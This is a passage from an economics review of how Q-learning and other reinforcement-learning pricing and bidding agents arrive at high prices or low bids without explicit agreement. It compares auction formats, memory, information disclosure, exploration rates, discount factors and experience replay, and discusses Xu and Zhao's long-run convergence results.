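| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In a second-price auction, every winning bid earns the same, so a bidder that has happened to win with 0.80 has no reason to lower its bid. Its rival then has to bid at least 0.80 to win, and the next time the two bid the same amount, that amount will be high. In a first-price auction, the winner learns to bid 0.35, and the rival can match that bid.

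Coupling then lowers both bids again. While both bidders bid 0.30, each earned 0.35 per auction, so the Q-value of that bid was close to 0.35 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 35. When both bid 0.35, they win just as often but pay more, and the Q-value of bidding 0.35 falls towards 32.5. The bidder that raised its bid first still has a Q-value of about 35 for bidding 0.30, because it has not made that bid since. The other bidder's Q-value for 0.30 is lower because it lost auctions at that bid, but if it is still above 32.5, both will return to 0.30.

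To test the role of this downward pull, the researchers added an artificial one to second-price auctions. With a probability that started at 62 percent and soon faded, a bidder chose the lowest bid whose Q-value was within 0.3 of the best. Bids then tended to settle below the equilibrium there too. This shows that a pull towards lower bids can produce low bids in either format. However, the researchers did not remove the natural pull from first-price auctions to see whether bids would rise. The weighted-average auctions support their account, since the incentive to win narrowly grows as the winner's own bid gets more weight.

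*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) describes such results as statistical errors made by bidders that use a misspecified model and cannot learn reward and punishment. Banchio and Skrzypacz reject the word "misspecified" because past bids have no direct effect on what a bid earns today. But they agree that each bidder treats a changing rival as a fixed environment. The old Q-value of 35 is an error of that kind, since it is correct only if the rival also returns to 0.30.

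### How low the bids go, and for how long

Bidders don't all end at 0.05, even though they do so well at low bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute this to early learning, when the rival bids almost at random and a bid of 0.05 nearly always loses. A bidder then has little chance to learn how profitable 0.05 is when both use it. They tested this explanation by adding bids from −0.3 to 0, which in effect let a bidder sit out. With these bids added, a bid of 0.05 won almost 30 percent of the time against a random rival, and more runs ended at the most profitable bids.

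A reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept, had a similar side effect. With a reserve of 0.2, final bids looked much like the original results with the lower part cut off. Bidding below the reserve became a way to sit out the auction, which helped the two bidders settle on the lowest bids still allowed. The reserve guaranteed the seller a minimum price but did not make the bidders compete.

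More rivals helped the seller somewhat. With three Q-learning bidders, low bids were harder to sustain at δ = 0.99 but reappeared at δ = 0.999. In another test, two Q-learning bidders faced a third bid drawn at random between 0 and 1. The pair's best shared bid would have been 0.5, but they mostly ended at 0.6 or 0.65, so they lost much of the gain from bidding low. Second-price auctions remained competitive in all these variations.

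The bidders might also have ended up at low bids only because they happened to be there when they stopped experimenting. At the published settings, a bidder makes only about 125 random bids in a million auctions, nearly all of them in the first 25,000. Most of its experimentation comes from the high starting Q-values. To test this explanation, Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 100 million auctions in each format with a constant exploration rate of 0.1 percent. The second-price bidders mostly bid 0.95. The first-price bidders mostly bid much less, but they kept moving between several low bids because each would eventually learn to outbid a rival that didn't change its bid.

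### Telling bidders the lowest winning bid

When Google changed its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A bidder with this number can calculate what each of its 19 possible bids would have earned and update all 19 Q-values after every auction, which is called synchronous updating.

In 500 first-price simulations with such bidders, Banchio and Skrzypacz found almost perfect competition, with bids stopping at about 0.90. Once both bidders have moved from 0.30 to 0.35, each calculates that 0.30 would have lost against the rival's current bid. The Q-value of 0.30 falls below that of 0.35, so neither bidder goes back. The next bid up looks better still, and the pair climbs one step at a time. Experimental bids sometimes bring both bidders back down, but they soon climb again.

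The lowest winning bid reveals what the rival has just bid, which is the kind of information a ban on memory would remove. Disclosing it made bidding more competitive here, because the bidders used it only to correct their Q-values. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn, though they did not simulate this, that bidders could instead store recent bids as a state and learn to take turns winning, in which case disclosure might encourage collusion. Bidders could still use the disclosed bid to correct their Q-values under a rule against storing rivals' bids in the state, but not under a rule against receiving those bids.

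A seller who runs an auction can choose both the payment rule and what to disclose. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that the switch to second-price rules is a remedy specific to auctions, with no obvious counterpart in shops, where customers pay the price each firm posts.

### Starting values, other learning programs and other goals

The low first-price bids depend heavily on the bidders' starting Q-values. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids and then varied the learning settings, running 100 simulations of 500,000 auctions for each version. With a constant exploration rate of 2.5 percent and starting Q-values of 100, bidders cycled and often returned to low bids. Changing only the starting values to 0 made the bidders converge to the equilibrium.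 Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought bids closer to the equilibrium.

Bichler and colleagues suggest that low bids are more stable when Q-values are high, which is consistent with the update rule. Two bidders that both bid 0.95 earn 0.025 each per auction, a discounted total of 2.5 at δ = 0.99, so they can keep bidding 0.95 only if the Q-values of all other bids are below 2.5. Q-values that start at 0 are already below that level, but those that start at 100 must fall much further to reach it. This cannot be the full explanation, because second-price bidders reach 0.95 from the same high start. But it fits Banchio and Mantegazza's finding that coupled agents can end up at either a collusive or a competitive resting point, depending on their starting Q-values.

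The low bids also depend on the rival's algorithm. When a Q-learning bidder faced the stateless algorithm Exp3, both eventually bid at the equilibrium, but more slowly than two Exp3 bidders did. Thompson sampling, which picks each bid according to its probability of being the best, also reached the equilibrium. Two bidders using UCB1, a version of the bandit algorithm that Hansen, Misra and Pai studied in pricing, bid low much as the original Q-learners did, but bids were significantly higher when a UCB1 bidder faced Exp3. Most other pairings of different algorithms were competitive, although a few that included Q-learning were not.

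The item was worth 1 to each of these bidders in every auction. In display advertising, the item's value changes with each person who views the page, so Bichler and colleagues also simulated three bidders whose values were random in every auction, and gave them 10 million auctions to learn. Q-learners with the original settings produced an average revenue of 0.506 in first-price auctions and 0.499 in second-price auctions, both close to the equilibrium prediction of about 0.50. The researchers changed both the number of bidders and their values, so it is unclear which change removed the low bids.

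The low revenue that some advertising exchanges have reported after switching to first-price auctions can arise without coupling. Firms that bid on behalf of advertisers often maximise the return on each dollar spent, (value − price) ÷ price, instead of profit. For three such bidders, the calculated equilibrium revenue is 0.344 with first-price rules and 0.502 with second-price rules. Revenue with Exp3 bidders was close to both figures. Switching to first-price rules would therefore reduce the seller's revenue by almost a third, even if every bidder played its best response.

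### Bidders that manage a budget

It is unclear how closely any of these programs resemble those companies use. Bichler and colleagues consider bandit algorithms natural candidates and cite their own work with bidding firms, but they note that companies do not reveal the details. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, argues that the dominant systems on large advertising platforms are budget-pacing programs, which solve the different problem of spreading a fixed budget over many auctions. A pacing program multiplies the value of each item by a number to get its bid. It lowers that number when it is spending too fast and raises it when it is spending too slowly.

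Rawat compared the two payment rules across several kinds of program. In each experiment, Rawat varied the settings together, using a plan that allows each setting's average effect to be estimated. The percentages below for bandits and pacing programs are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Bidding program | Runs | Revenue with first-price rules, compared with second-price |
| --- | --- | --- |
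| Q-learning, fixed values | 1,024 | No significant difference (0.819 and 0.813) |
| Q-learning, random values | 192 | 11 percent lower |
| LinUCB (bandit) | 768 | 19 percent lower |
| Thompson sampling (bandit) | 192 | 9 percent lower |
| Budget pacing, multiplicative adjustment | 512 | 9 percent higher |
| Budget pacing, adjustment by cumulative error | 512 | 29 percent higher |

The bandits in this comparison received a signal of the item's value, and some also received information about the previous auction. For the pacing programs, the size of the budget mattered far more than the payment rule. A pacing program may bid low just to save money. Based on these results, a seller who mistook this for collusion and switched to second-price rules would lose revenue.

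The first row averages over very different settings, which may explain why it seems to contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz. Half the runs had δ = 0, half had four bidders instead of two, and half had a reserve price of 0.5. First-price revenue was lower relative to second-price revenue when δ was high and when bidders updated one Q-value at a time, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz. The bidders also explored much more than in that study. With the usual random exploration, each made roughly 20,000 to 45,000 random bids in 100,000 auctions, compared with about 125 in a million.

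The same experiment weakens the case for disclosure. In first-price auctions, bidders that updated every Q-value paid about 0.035 less on average than bidders that updated only one, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz had found that bidders updating every Q-value paid far more. The reason for the reversal is unknown, because Rawat ranks settings by their effect on revenue and does not investigate how the bidders produce that effect.

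In Rawat's experiment with fixed values, half the Q-learning bidders had no memory and the other half could base their bids on the previous winning bid. Revenue was about 0.036 higher with memory, so removing it made bidding slightly less competitive on average. Nearly all of the difference came from auctions without a reserve price, where it was about 0.08.

When values were random, the result was reversed. Bidders that saw both the previous winning bid and their own signal paid about 0.10 less (just under a fifth) than those that saw only their signal. They may have learned to coordinate, or they may have learned less about each situation because their tables had more rows to fill. It isn't possible to tell which from revenue alone.

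## Whether high prices without memory last

In Banchio and Skrzypacz's longest simulation of first-price auctions, the bidders were still moving between several low bids after 100 million auctions. No simulation, however long, can rule out that they would have become competitive later. Xu and Zhao prove that in games of this kind, two memoryless agents that never stop exploring eventually spend almost all their time at the one-shot equilibrium, if they explore rarely enough. Their simulations show that reaching it can take billions of experiments.

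### The long-run result

The proof covers the winner-takes-all games described earlier, in which two agents can get stuck at any shared price once exploration ends. It also requires that a firm is never worse off when its rival raises its price. The two-price game meets these conditions. Price competition between identical products and auctions in which the winner pays its own bid, the rival's bid or a mixture of the two also meet them if the available prices or bids are close enough together. The only equilibrium is for both firms to charge the lowest price (or make the highest bid).

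Xu and Zhao let each agent explore with the same small probability ε in every period, forever, so exploration eventually moves the pair out of any resting point. A state is one combination of the two agents' Q-values. Over a very long time, the pair spends a fixed share of periods in each state. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not shrink to zero as ε approaches zero.

Under Xu and Zhao's Theorem 1, only one state is stochastically stable. In that state, both agents charge the equilibrium price, and their Q-values for all other prices are correct given that the rival charges the equilibrium price. So as exploration becomes rarer, the share of time the agents spend at high prices falls to zero.

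The two-price game with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9 shows why the equilibrium is hard to leave. Both agents charge the low price, which has a Q-value of 10. The high price has a Q-value of 9, because an agent that tries it alone earns 0 and then expects 0.9 × 10. A solo trial therefore leaves the Q-value of the high price at 9. The rival earns 3 that period, which temporarily raises its Q-value for the low price. The Q-value of the high price rises only if both agents try it in the same period, and one joint trial raises it from 9 to 9.2. It would take seven joint trials to raise it above 10, and any solo trial in between would pull it back towards 9.

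The high-price resting point has no such protection. Each solo undercut raises the Q-value of the low price, and the increase remains after the agent returns to the high price, so solo trials are enough to make one agent start undercutting. If ε is 0.001, each agent explores about once every 1,000 periods, but both explore together only about once every million. If ε is 0.0001, the intervals are 10,000 and 100 million periods. Lower exploration rates therefore favour the equilibrium more, because joint exploration becomes rarer relative to solo exploration.

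With more than two prices, a price war can end with both agents back at higher prices, so the proof cannot rule out cycles by ranking the resting points by price alone. Xu and Zhao instead rank them first by one agent's Q-values for the lowest prices. An agent charges the price with the highest Q-value, and only that price's Q-value changes while it does so. If the agent then switches to another price, the Q-value of the abandoned price must have fallen. Each round of undercutting and rebound therefore leaves some low price with a lower, more realistic Q-value, even if the market price returns to where it began.

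The proof uses a path on which only the other agent explores, so nothing raises those Q-values again. From every high-price resting point, one exploratory move can lead to a resting point that ranks closer to equilibrium. Computers store Q-values with limited precision, so there are finitely many resting points and the path must end at the equilibrium. This shows that such a path exists, but in an ordinary run both agents explore, and reaching the equilibrium can take far longer.

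### Why it can take so long

After a price war lowers a low price's Q-value, random exploration also partly reverses the drop. In the earlier example, trials of a very low price pushed its Q-value towards 18.5, far above the value of charging that price permanently. If a price war has since lowered the Q-value to 15, one random trial from the shared high price raises it to 15.35, because the δ max Q term includes profits that the agent expects to earn at the high price. The agent is then more likely to try the low price in the next price war, which sets off another rebound.

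Trying a profitable undercut therefore moves the pair towards equilibrium, while trying an unprofitable one moves it away. Xu and Zhao compare this to a random walk that ends when it reaches equilibrium.

The researchers measured how long the walk takes in a market with identical products, no production costs and 100 prices between 0.1 and 1. In equilibrium both firms charge 0.1. The agents explored once in 10 billion periods on average, too rarely to simulate every period. But once each agent has settled on a price, nothing random happens until the next exploration, so the researchers calculated where the Q-values would end up and skipped ahead. They ran 100 sessions for each combination of learning settings, starting from the highest Q-values that the market could justify, which makes convergence harder.

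The natural unit of time is 1/ε periods, in which each agent explores once on average. When both agents explored at random, the average time to equilibrium ranged from about 260 to 6.1 billion of these units, depending on the settings, with a median of about 1,700. In another 7 percent of settings, the agents did not reach equilibrium before the researchers stopped the run.

Xu and Zhao then changed which prices the agents could try. With one agent exploring at random and the other not exploring, every setting converged, and the slowest took 140,000 units. The median time rose slightly, to about 2,100, presumably because the pair made fewer useful trials. Switching off one agent's exploration made convergence much faster where it had been slow and changed little where it was already quick, which is good evidence that exploration can hold back convergence.

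To explain the differences between settings, the researchers fitted a simple model. The pair starts L steps away from equilibrium. In each unit of time it moves one step closer with probability p, one step back with probability q, and otherwise stays put. If p and q differ, the expected time to reach equilibrium is

H = L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² × [(q/p)^L − 1].

If they are equal, it is L(L + 1)/(2p). What matters most is whether p or q is larger. When p is larger, the term (q/p)^L soon vanishes and the time grows roughly in proportion to L. When q is larger, the same term makes the time grow exponentially. The table gives the results for two probabilities, 0.092 and 0.072, in either order:

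| Steps to equilibrium (L) | Forward 0.092, back 0.072 | Forward 0.072, back 0.092 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 340 | 1,900 |
| 20 | 820 | 30,000 |
| 40 | 1,800 | 4.2 million |

The right-hand column uses approximately the probabilities that Xu and Zhao's estimates give for two randomly exploring agents with αδ = 0.1.

The model explains over 99 percent of the variation in the logarithm of convergence times. However, the researchers inferred p, q and L from only the average times and assumptions about which learning settings affect each of them, instead of counting forward and backward steps. The experiments that restricted exploration are more direct evidence for the mechanism.

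### The discount factor and the learning rate

Two combinations of α and δ determine the speed in this model. The product α(1 − δ) is the rate at which a price's Q-value approaches its long-run value while the agent keeps charging that price. A lower rate makes the steps smaller and the walk longer. Xu and Zhao estimate that halving it roughly triples L. The product αδ determines how much the current best Q-value raises the Q-value of a price the agent is only trying out. Raising αδ makes steps in both directions more likely, but it has a larger effect on backward steps. With random exploration, backward steps outnumber forward steps once αδ exceeds roughly 0.02.

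A higher discount factor therefore hurts competition both by lengthening the walk and by biasing it away from equilibrium. With α at 0.15, the published coefficients imply a convergence time of about 600 units at δ = 0.5, about 400,000 at δ = 0.8 and several trillion at δ = 0.9. The last two figures are extrapolations beyond the range of settings used to estimate the model, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful. But Xu and Zhao found that the model's predictions outside that range closely matched new simulations.

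Lowering the learning rate α makes the walk longer but also makes steps towards equilibrium more likely. At δ = 0.75, as α falls, the convergence time first rises, then drops sharply when forward steps become more likely than backward ones, and finally rises again. At δ = 0.5 and 0.25 it only rises, because the walk is still short when forward steps become more likely, so the change saves less time. A regulator who wanted faster convergence would need to know the discount factor before choosing whether to require a higher or lower learning rate.

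The gain from undercutting also matters. In the investment game that Banchio and Mantegazza studied, a higher growth factor g makes defection less attractive. Xu and Zhao found that convergence times rose steeply with g. At g = 1.87, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains only 7 percent as much as the cooperator loses. Even then, agents with α = 0.005 eventually defected.

### Price cycles and the order of the limits

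Banchio and Mantegazza find a collusive resting point that lasts as long as agents explore at a moderate rate, while Xu and Zhao find that only the equilibrium lasts. The two analyses take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza hold the exploration rate fixed and let the learning rate approach zero, so an agent explores many times before its Q-values change noticeably. Xu and Zhao hold the learning rate fixed and let the exploration rate approach zero, so the two agents settle completely before either explores again.

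Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations are closer to the first case. With ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, an agent explores about once every 10 periods, but the Q-value of a price it charges every period takes about 140 periods to cover half the distance to its long-run value. An experiment in which exploration decays to zero moves from the first case to the second, so neither theory describes all of it.

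The other difference is that two agents that start out identical remain identical in Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation, whereas in an actual run one happens to explore before the other and their Q-values drift apart. Xu and Zhao's route to equilibrium depends on this asymmetry. Once the asymmetry is large enough for the agents to reach the equilibrium, they rarely leave it.

Xu and Zhao tested the continuous-time theory outside its original settings. The theory predicts more cooperation with less exploration, but when they cut ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.99, cooperation became rarer for g up to 1.6 and disappeared for most of that range. Because the theory relies on small learning rates, cutting α from 0.05 to 0.005 at the lower exploration rate should have brought the simulations closer to it. Instead, agents cooperated only when g was about 1.8 or more. These tests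 show that the theory is unreliable when exploration is rare, but not that it fails at the 10 percent rate for which Banchio and Mantegazza reported a good fit.

The two papers also disagree about the role of the price cycles. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupling causes the collusion, while Xu and Zhao call the cycles the appearance of collusion rather than its essence. In their account, a cycle by itself doesn't keep prices high, because each one lowers the inflated Q-values. Prices stay high only because random exploration inflates those values again.

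These explanations are more compatible than that contrast suggests. Coupling explains why a price war ends with both agents returning to a high price, and re-inflation explains why the pair can keep having price wars. Re-inflation is most convincing in a market with 100 prices, where many random trials land on a price too low to be profitable. In a prisoner's dilemma every undercut is profitable, so Xu and Zhao have to argue that a barely profitable undercut has much the same effect as an unprofitable one.

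Xu and Zhao apply the same reasoning to auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz attributed low first-price bids to the incentive to win narrowly. Xu and Zhao agree that convergence slows as the winner's own bid gets more weight in the payment, even if bidders try only their best responses. In that case, though, the time to converge rises to little more than 10,000 explorations. Convergence becomes prohibitively slow when bidders also try much higher bids, which win but earn very little, like the very low prices in the pricing game. They conclude that both auction formats lead to the same equilibrium in the long run and differ only in how fast bidders reach it.

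### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem covers two agents in winner-takes-all markets, so it does not apply to the logit market that Calvano and colleagues used. Xu and Zhao report that a companion paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Competition* (2026), extends their analysis to such markets and to quantity competition. That proof is more elaborate because the agents need not get stuck at the same price. But all the convergence times above come from winner-takes-all games, and they may be a poor guide to how long agents would take to converge with smoother demand.

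The theorem also assumes that an agent is about as likely to experiment with a price that has a very low Q-value as with one that has a high Q-value. This does not hold for agents that use the Boltzmann rule, as Waltman and Kaymak's did. At temperature T, the probability of trying a price whose Q-value is below the best one by some gap is roughly e^(−gap/T). When T is close to zero, two agents may therefore be more likely to experiment at the same time with prices that have small gaps than one agent is to experiment alone with a price that has a large gap.

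In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derived the exact condition under which this reverses the long-run outcome for memoryless agents. The following example uses the formula in Dolgopolov's 2021 draft, where the agents estimate only current profit, so δ is 0. It changes the two-price game so that each firm earns 0.5 instead of 1 when both charge the low price. The total gap the agents have to overcome on each route determines which price is stable as T approaches zero.

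For the agents to leave the high price, one of them must try the low price, whose Q-value is 1.5 lower (0.5 against 2). Leaving the low price takes repeated joint trials of the high one, until both agents learn that it is more profitable. The high price's Q-value starts at 0, so each agent first faces a gap of 0.5. With α = 0.15, the first joint trial raises that Q-value to 0.3, which reduces each agent's gap to 0.2, and the second trial makes the high price rank first. The gaps total 2 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 1.4, less than the gap of 1.5 for leaving the high price, so the high price is stable. With α = 0.1, the agents need three joint trials and the total rises to 1.84, so the low price is stable.

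The low price is stable at every learning rate in the original two-price game, where each firm earns 1 when both charge it. It is also the stable price in any prisoner's dilemma if the learning rate is low enough. This condition does not depend on the profit from undercutting a rival (3 in the original game), although that profit is central to the condition for grim trigger. Like Xu and Zhao, Dolgopolov finds that only defection is stable under the constant exploration they assume.

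Firms may also have no reason to choose the kind of exploration under which high prices disappear. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, two firms each pick a constant exploration rate for their memoryless agent to maximise its long-run average profit. In every equilibrium of this choice, both earn more than the competitive profit. A firm whose agent never explores does well against one whose agent does, because its own agent settles at the competitive price while the other keeps trying higher prices and losing customers. If neither agent explores, some collusion is possible. These results don't contradict Xu and Zhao's theorem, because the exploration rates do not shrink towards zero.

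### Hourly and daily prices

A real seller would have to explore much more often than once in 10 billion periods for any of this to matter. Suppose each agent picks a random price in 1 percent of periods. If the number of explorations needed stays the same, Xu and Zhao's times for two randomly exploring agents translate as follows:

| Setting | Periods | Repricing every hour | Repricing every day |
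| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest | 26,000 | 3 years | 71 years |
| Median | 170,000 | 19 years | 470 years |
| Slowest that converged | 610 billion | 70 million years | 1.7 billion years |

The conversion is rough. Xu and Zhao found nearly the same number of explorations at exploration rates of one in 100,000 and one in 10 billion, but at 1 percent the agents may not settle between explorations, and they explore at the same time more often. A higher rate would in theory shorten the wait, but the seller would lose more money on badly chosen prices, and the agents would be closer to the conditions in which Banchio and Mantegazza found lasting cycles.

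The times may also overstate how long customers pay high prices. Xu and Zhao count a pair as having converged only when the equilibrium price has a higher Q-value than every other price, and the market price could fall a long way before then. On the other hand, their simulations hold costs and demand constant. For a seller that reprices daily, both would change many times within 71 years, and each change could make the Q-values wrong again.

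If a firm reprices hourly and has a low discount factor, prices could plausibly become competitive within the working life of its pricing program. At discount factors near 0.95, which most pricing experiments use, they would not. An authority that removed memory from agents with these higher discount factors and waited for the remaining high prices to fall on their own would be relying on a result that holds only over a period longer than any market lasts.

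## Learning settings that decide the price once memory is gone

High prices that remain after memory is removed can take decades to fall, but some learning settings can bring them down within a few hundred periods. How quickly an agent learns that undercutting is profitable also depends on which Q-values it updates, how much it explores, how much weight it puts on the future and which past data it trains on. The settings that bring prices down faster require information or cost money, and a firm may earn more without them.

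### Updating the prices the agent did not charge

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared synchronous and asynchronous updating in a market for identical products. Customers buy one unit per period from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 10, and firms with equal prices split the sale. A unit costs 2 to make. With 100 available prices up to 10, the one-shot equilibrium prices are 2.03 and 2.13, and the monopoly price is 10.

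The agents had no memory, a discount factor δ of 0 and a learning rate α of 0.1. They never chose a price at random and explored only because their Q-values started between 10 and 20, above the highest possible profit of 8.

In all 100 runs with synchronous updating, prices settled at 2.13 after about 105 periods. With asynchronous updating, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. The slowest of these runs took about 4,600 periods to settle.

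One run shows how the asynchronous agents reached such high prices. For more than 1,100 periods, every price firm 1 tried earned less than that price's Q-value. Then one price earned more, and firm 1 kept charging it. Its rival sold nothing and tried one price after another until it happened to match firm 1. The firms matched prices 22 times before a match lasted, at 8.89 in period 1,645. Each firm then earned about 3.4 per period, more than its Q-value for any other price. A firm could have earned 6.8 by undercutting to 8.79, but neither agent updated the Q-value of that price again.

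A synchronous agent would not have stayed at 8.89. In every period that its rival charged that price, it would have updated its Q-value for 8.79 towards 6.8, and it would soon have undercut. Asker and colleagues prove that if δ is 0, synchronous agents can settle only at a one-shot equilibrium, whatever the profit function and even if they can see past prices. Asynchronous agents can settle at any price on the list, depending on their starting Q-values.

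The guarantee fails for patient agents with memory. With δ at 0.95, last period's prices in the state and the list cut to 25 prices, synchronous agents settled at a median of 6.25 and asynchronous agents at 10. The highest one-shot equilibrium price on this list is 2.51. A synchronous agent correctly calculates what an untried price would have earned in the current period, then adds its estimate of the value of the state that price would have led to. Once agents settle, they never visit that state, so they never correct the estimate. If the estimate is low enough, undercutting looks unprofitable.

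Without memory, each synchronous update adds the same future value to the profit from every price, as in the two-price game earlier, so the agents can settle only at a one-shot equilibrium, whatever δ is. Synchronous updating is therefore more reliable without memory.

Asker and colleagues also ran asynchronous agents with and without memory on the shorter price list:

| Past prices in the state | δ | Mean final price |
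| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 0 | 8.33 |
| Yes | 0 | 8.73 |
| Yes | 0.95 | 9.83 |

The agents in the first row have neither memory nor any concern for the future, yet about four-fifths of the last row's rise above 2.51 remains. No run combined a δ of 0.95 with no memory, so the table does not show how much memory alone contributes when agents are patient.

### What an agent has to know about demand

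To update every Q-value exactly, an agent needs its rival's price, its own costs and a formula for demand. Auction bidders don't need the formula if the seller discloses the lowest winning bid, but a shop has to estimate how many customers it would have had at another price.

Asker and colleagues therefore tested a version that needs much less information. The agent uses its own costs and sales, and the assumption that it would not sell more at a higher price. It has no access to the rival's price or the demand formula.

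Suppose this agent and its rival both charge 6, so the agent sells half a unit and earns 2. At 9 it would have sold at most half a unit and earned at most 3.5, so if its Q-value for 9 is above 3.5, it lowers that value as if it had earned 3.5. At 5 it would have sold at least half a unit and earned at least 1.5, so it raises its Q-value for 5 if that value is below 1.5. If the agent instead sells nothing at 6, it would have sold nothing at any higher price either, so it lowers the Q-values of all those prices towards 0 at once.

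In 100 runs with no memory and the discount factor δ set to 0, these agents settled on prices between 2.03 and 3.84, at least ten times as fast as ordinary asynchronous agents. The Q-values for high prices started out inflated but fell early, so both agents mostly tried low prices.

Prices did not always fall to the equilibrium, because the rule underestimates the gain from undercutting. After the tie at 6, a price of 5.90 would have won the whole market and earned 3.90. The agent can infer only that it would have sold at least half a unit and earned at least 1.95, which is less than the 2 it earned from the tie. Two agents can therefore settle at a shared price above the equilibrium.

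The rule also helped less in other settings. With δ at 0.95 and last period's prices in the state, it lowered the median from 10 to 7.50, and adding a third firm lowered it only to 9.17. The effect was also weaker in a market with logit demand, where the products differ. Updating every Q-value does not always make agents more competitive, as Rawat's auctions showed.

### How much to explore, and who does it

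Exploration needs no knowledge of demand, but it did little to lower prices in the same market. Asker and colleagues had memoryless, asynchronous agents sometimes choose random prices, less and less often over 10,000 periods, and then let them settle. They ran each version 100 times. The first column below is calculated from their formula for the exploration rate.

| Random prices per agent | Exploration rate at the end | Median final price | Range |
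| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 10 | 0.01% | 8.03 | 5.36–10 |
| About 200 | 1% | 7.68 | 3.04–10 |
| About 1,300 | 10% | 6.27 | 2.73–10 |
| About 4,400 | 40% | 4.15 | 2.13–10 |

Even agents that picked their price at random in 44 percent of periods ended at a median of almost twice the competitive price, and some ended at the monopoly price. A fifth of the random prices were below cost, so the firm lost money on any sales it made at them. Some of the random prices also predicted later profits poorly, because the rival was choosing random prices at the same time.

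Prices also depend on whether both agents explore. In Lambin's 2024 simulations, described earlier, prices fell to the one-shot equilibrium when an established firm had stopped exploring but a new competitor had not. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* proves a similar result for a class of games that includes price competition with logit demand.

In the proof, one agent never explores, so it updates only the Q-value of the price it currently prefers. Eventually, the exploring rival charges the competitive price many times in a row. This lowers the non-exploring agent's Q-values for higher prices until the competitive price has the highest Q-value. Without exploration, the agent cannot raise the other Q-values again, so it charges the competitive price forever. The exploring agent then learns that the competitive price is its best response.

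A designer could use this result by letting only one agent explore. But the firm whose agent explores loses out, so it would do better if its agent stopped exploring too. High prices could then return.

The same paper simulates firms' choice of exploration rates in the logit market from Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, using 15 prices from the competitive to the monopoly level. It tests 1,600 pairs of exploration rates, running each pair 50 times for 2 million periods. There were two equilibria, one in which neither firm explored and one in which both explored at the same rate. That shared rate was higher than the one that would have maximised their joint profit. From most starting points, the firms' best responses led towards the second equilibrium.

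Simulations of a prisoner's dilemma show why firms explore this much. The agent that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and it takes advantage of its rival until the rival learns this too. But if it explores too much, the periods of high prices disappear and both firms are worse off. Banchio and Mantegazza derived a limit on the exploration rate above which agents stop cooperating, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* notes that Abada and Lambin (2022) found a similar limit in simulations.

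Firms acting in their own interest therefore explore enough to reduce their joint profit, but not enough to make prices competitive. With more firms, each has less effect on whether high prices last, so each has more reason to explore, and profits fall further.

### The discount factor

As explained earlier, a memoryless agent loses nothing in principle when δ is set to 0, and it learns to undercut faster (in 7 trials instead of 23 in one example).

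A firm could not easily defend a high δ as a measure of its patience. Frick calculates that if prices change every half hour, a δ of 0.99 gives profit a year from now a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁷. No firm is that impatient, so δ is better understood as a setting that affects how the agent learns.

Lowering δ is not enough to make prices competitive, though. The memoryless agents that settled at a median of 8.34 already had a δ of 0. Some newer programs have no discount factor. Frick's agents, for example, maximise average profit per period, so a rule about δ would not apply to them.

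### Training on stored experience

Table-based Q-learning uses each observation once and then discards it. Many newer programs keep a buffer that records the state, the price charged, the profit and the next state for each recent period. Training on these records again later is called experience replay.

A pricing program uses the records in its buffer to adjust its estimates, but when it chooses a price, its only input is the current state. A buffer is therefore not state memory, even if it contains thousands of past prices. A memoryless agent could train on a buffer and still be unable to look up whether its rival cut its price last period. An agent that does have past prices in its state can learn to ignore them.

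In *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay* (Han, 2021), agents learned to ignore last period's prices, even though the state included them. The market was again the logit duopoly, with δ at 0.95. Each agent used a small neural network instead of a table to estimate the Q-values of all 15 prices. The agent stored the last 2,000 periods and, in every period, trained the network on 128 of them drawn at random.

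After a million periods, the agents mostly charged 1.47 or 1.51, close to the one-shot equilibrium price of 1.473, and never more than 1.63. If both had always charged the average of about 1.50, their profit gain would have been about 0.10. Each agent's preferred price did not depend on what the two agents had charged in the previous period. When Han forced one agent to cut its price, both immediately returned to their usual prices.

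Han argues that the similarity between successive periods helps agents coordinate, and that random draws break up this pattern. Training on just the latest 128 periods raised prices, but only to slightly above 1.51.

Another change to the training data had a much larger effect. In Han's rank experience replay, an agent stores only the periods in which it earned no more than its rival. Both agents then settled at a price of 1.79, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.89. They still ignored last period's prices and did not punish a forced price cut. In this market the firm with the lower price always earns more, so the buffer leaves out every period in which the agent undercut its rival. Without those periods, the agents could hardly learn that undercutting was profitable.

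The low prices under random replay depended on other conditions:

- **Speed of training.** When the network learned at a ten-thousandth of the default rate, the agents ended at 1.67. At that speed, the final price also depended on the starting Q-values.
- **The opponent.** Against an ordinary Q-learning agent, prices often failed to settle. In one run that did, the agent with random replay charged 1.59 while its rival cycled between 1.59 and 1.79.
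- **The neural network.** When a table-based agent trained on one random record per period, low prices became more common, but so did prices of 1.91 and above.

The last result suggests that random replay was not the only cause of the low prices. Each training step changes a neural network's estimates for many prices at once. Frick considers this closer to synchronous updating, although the program has no information about what the other prices would have earned.

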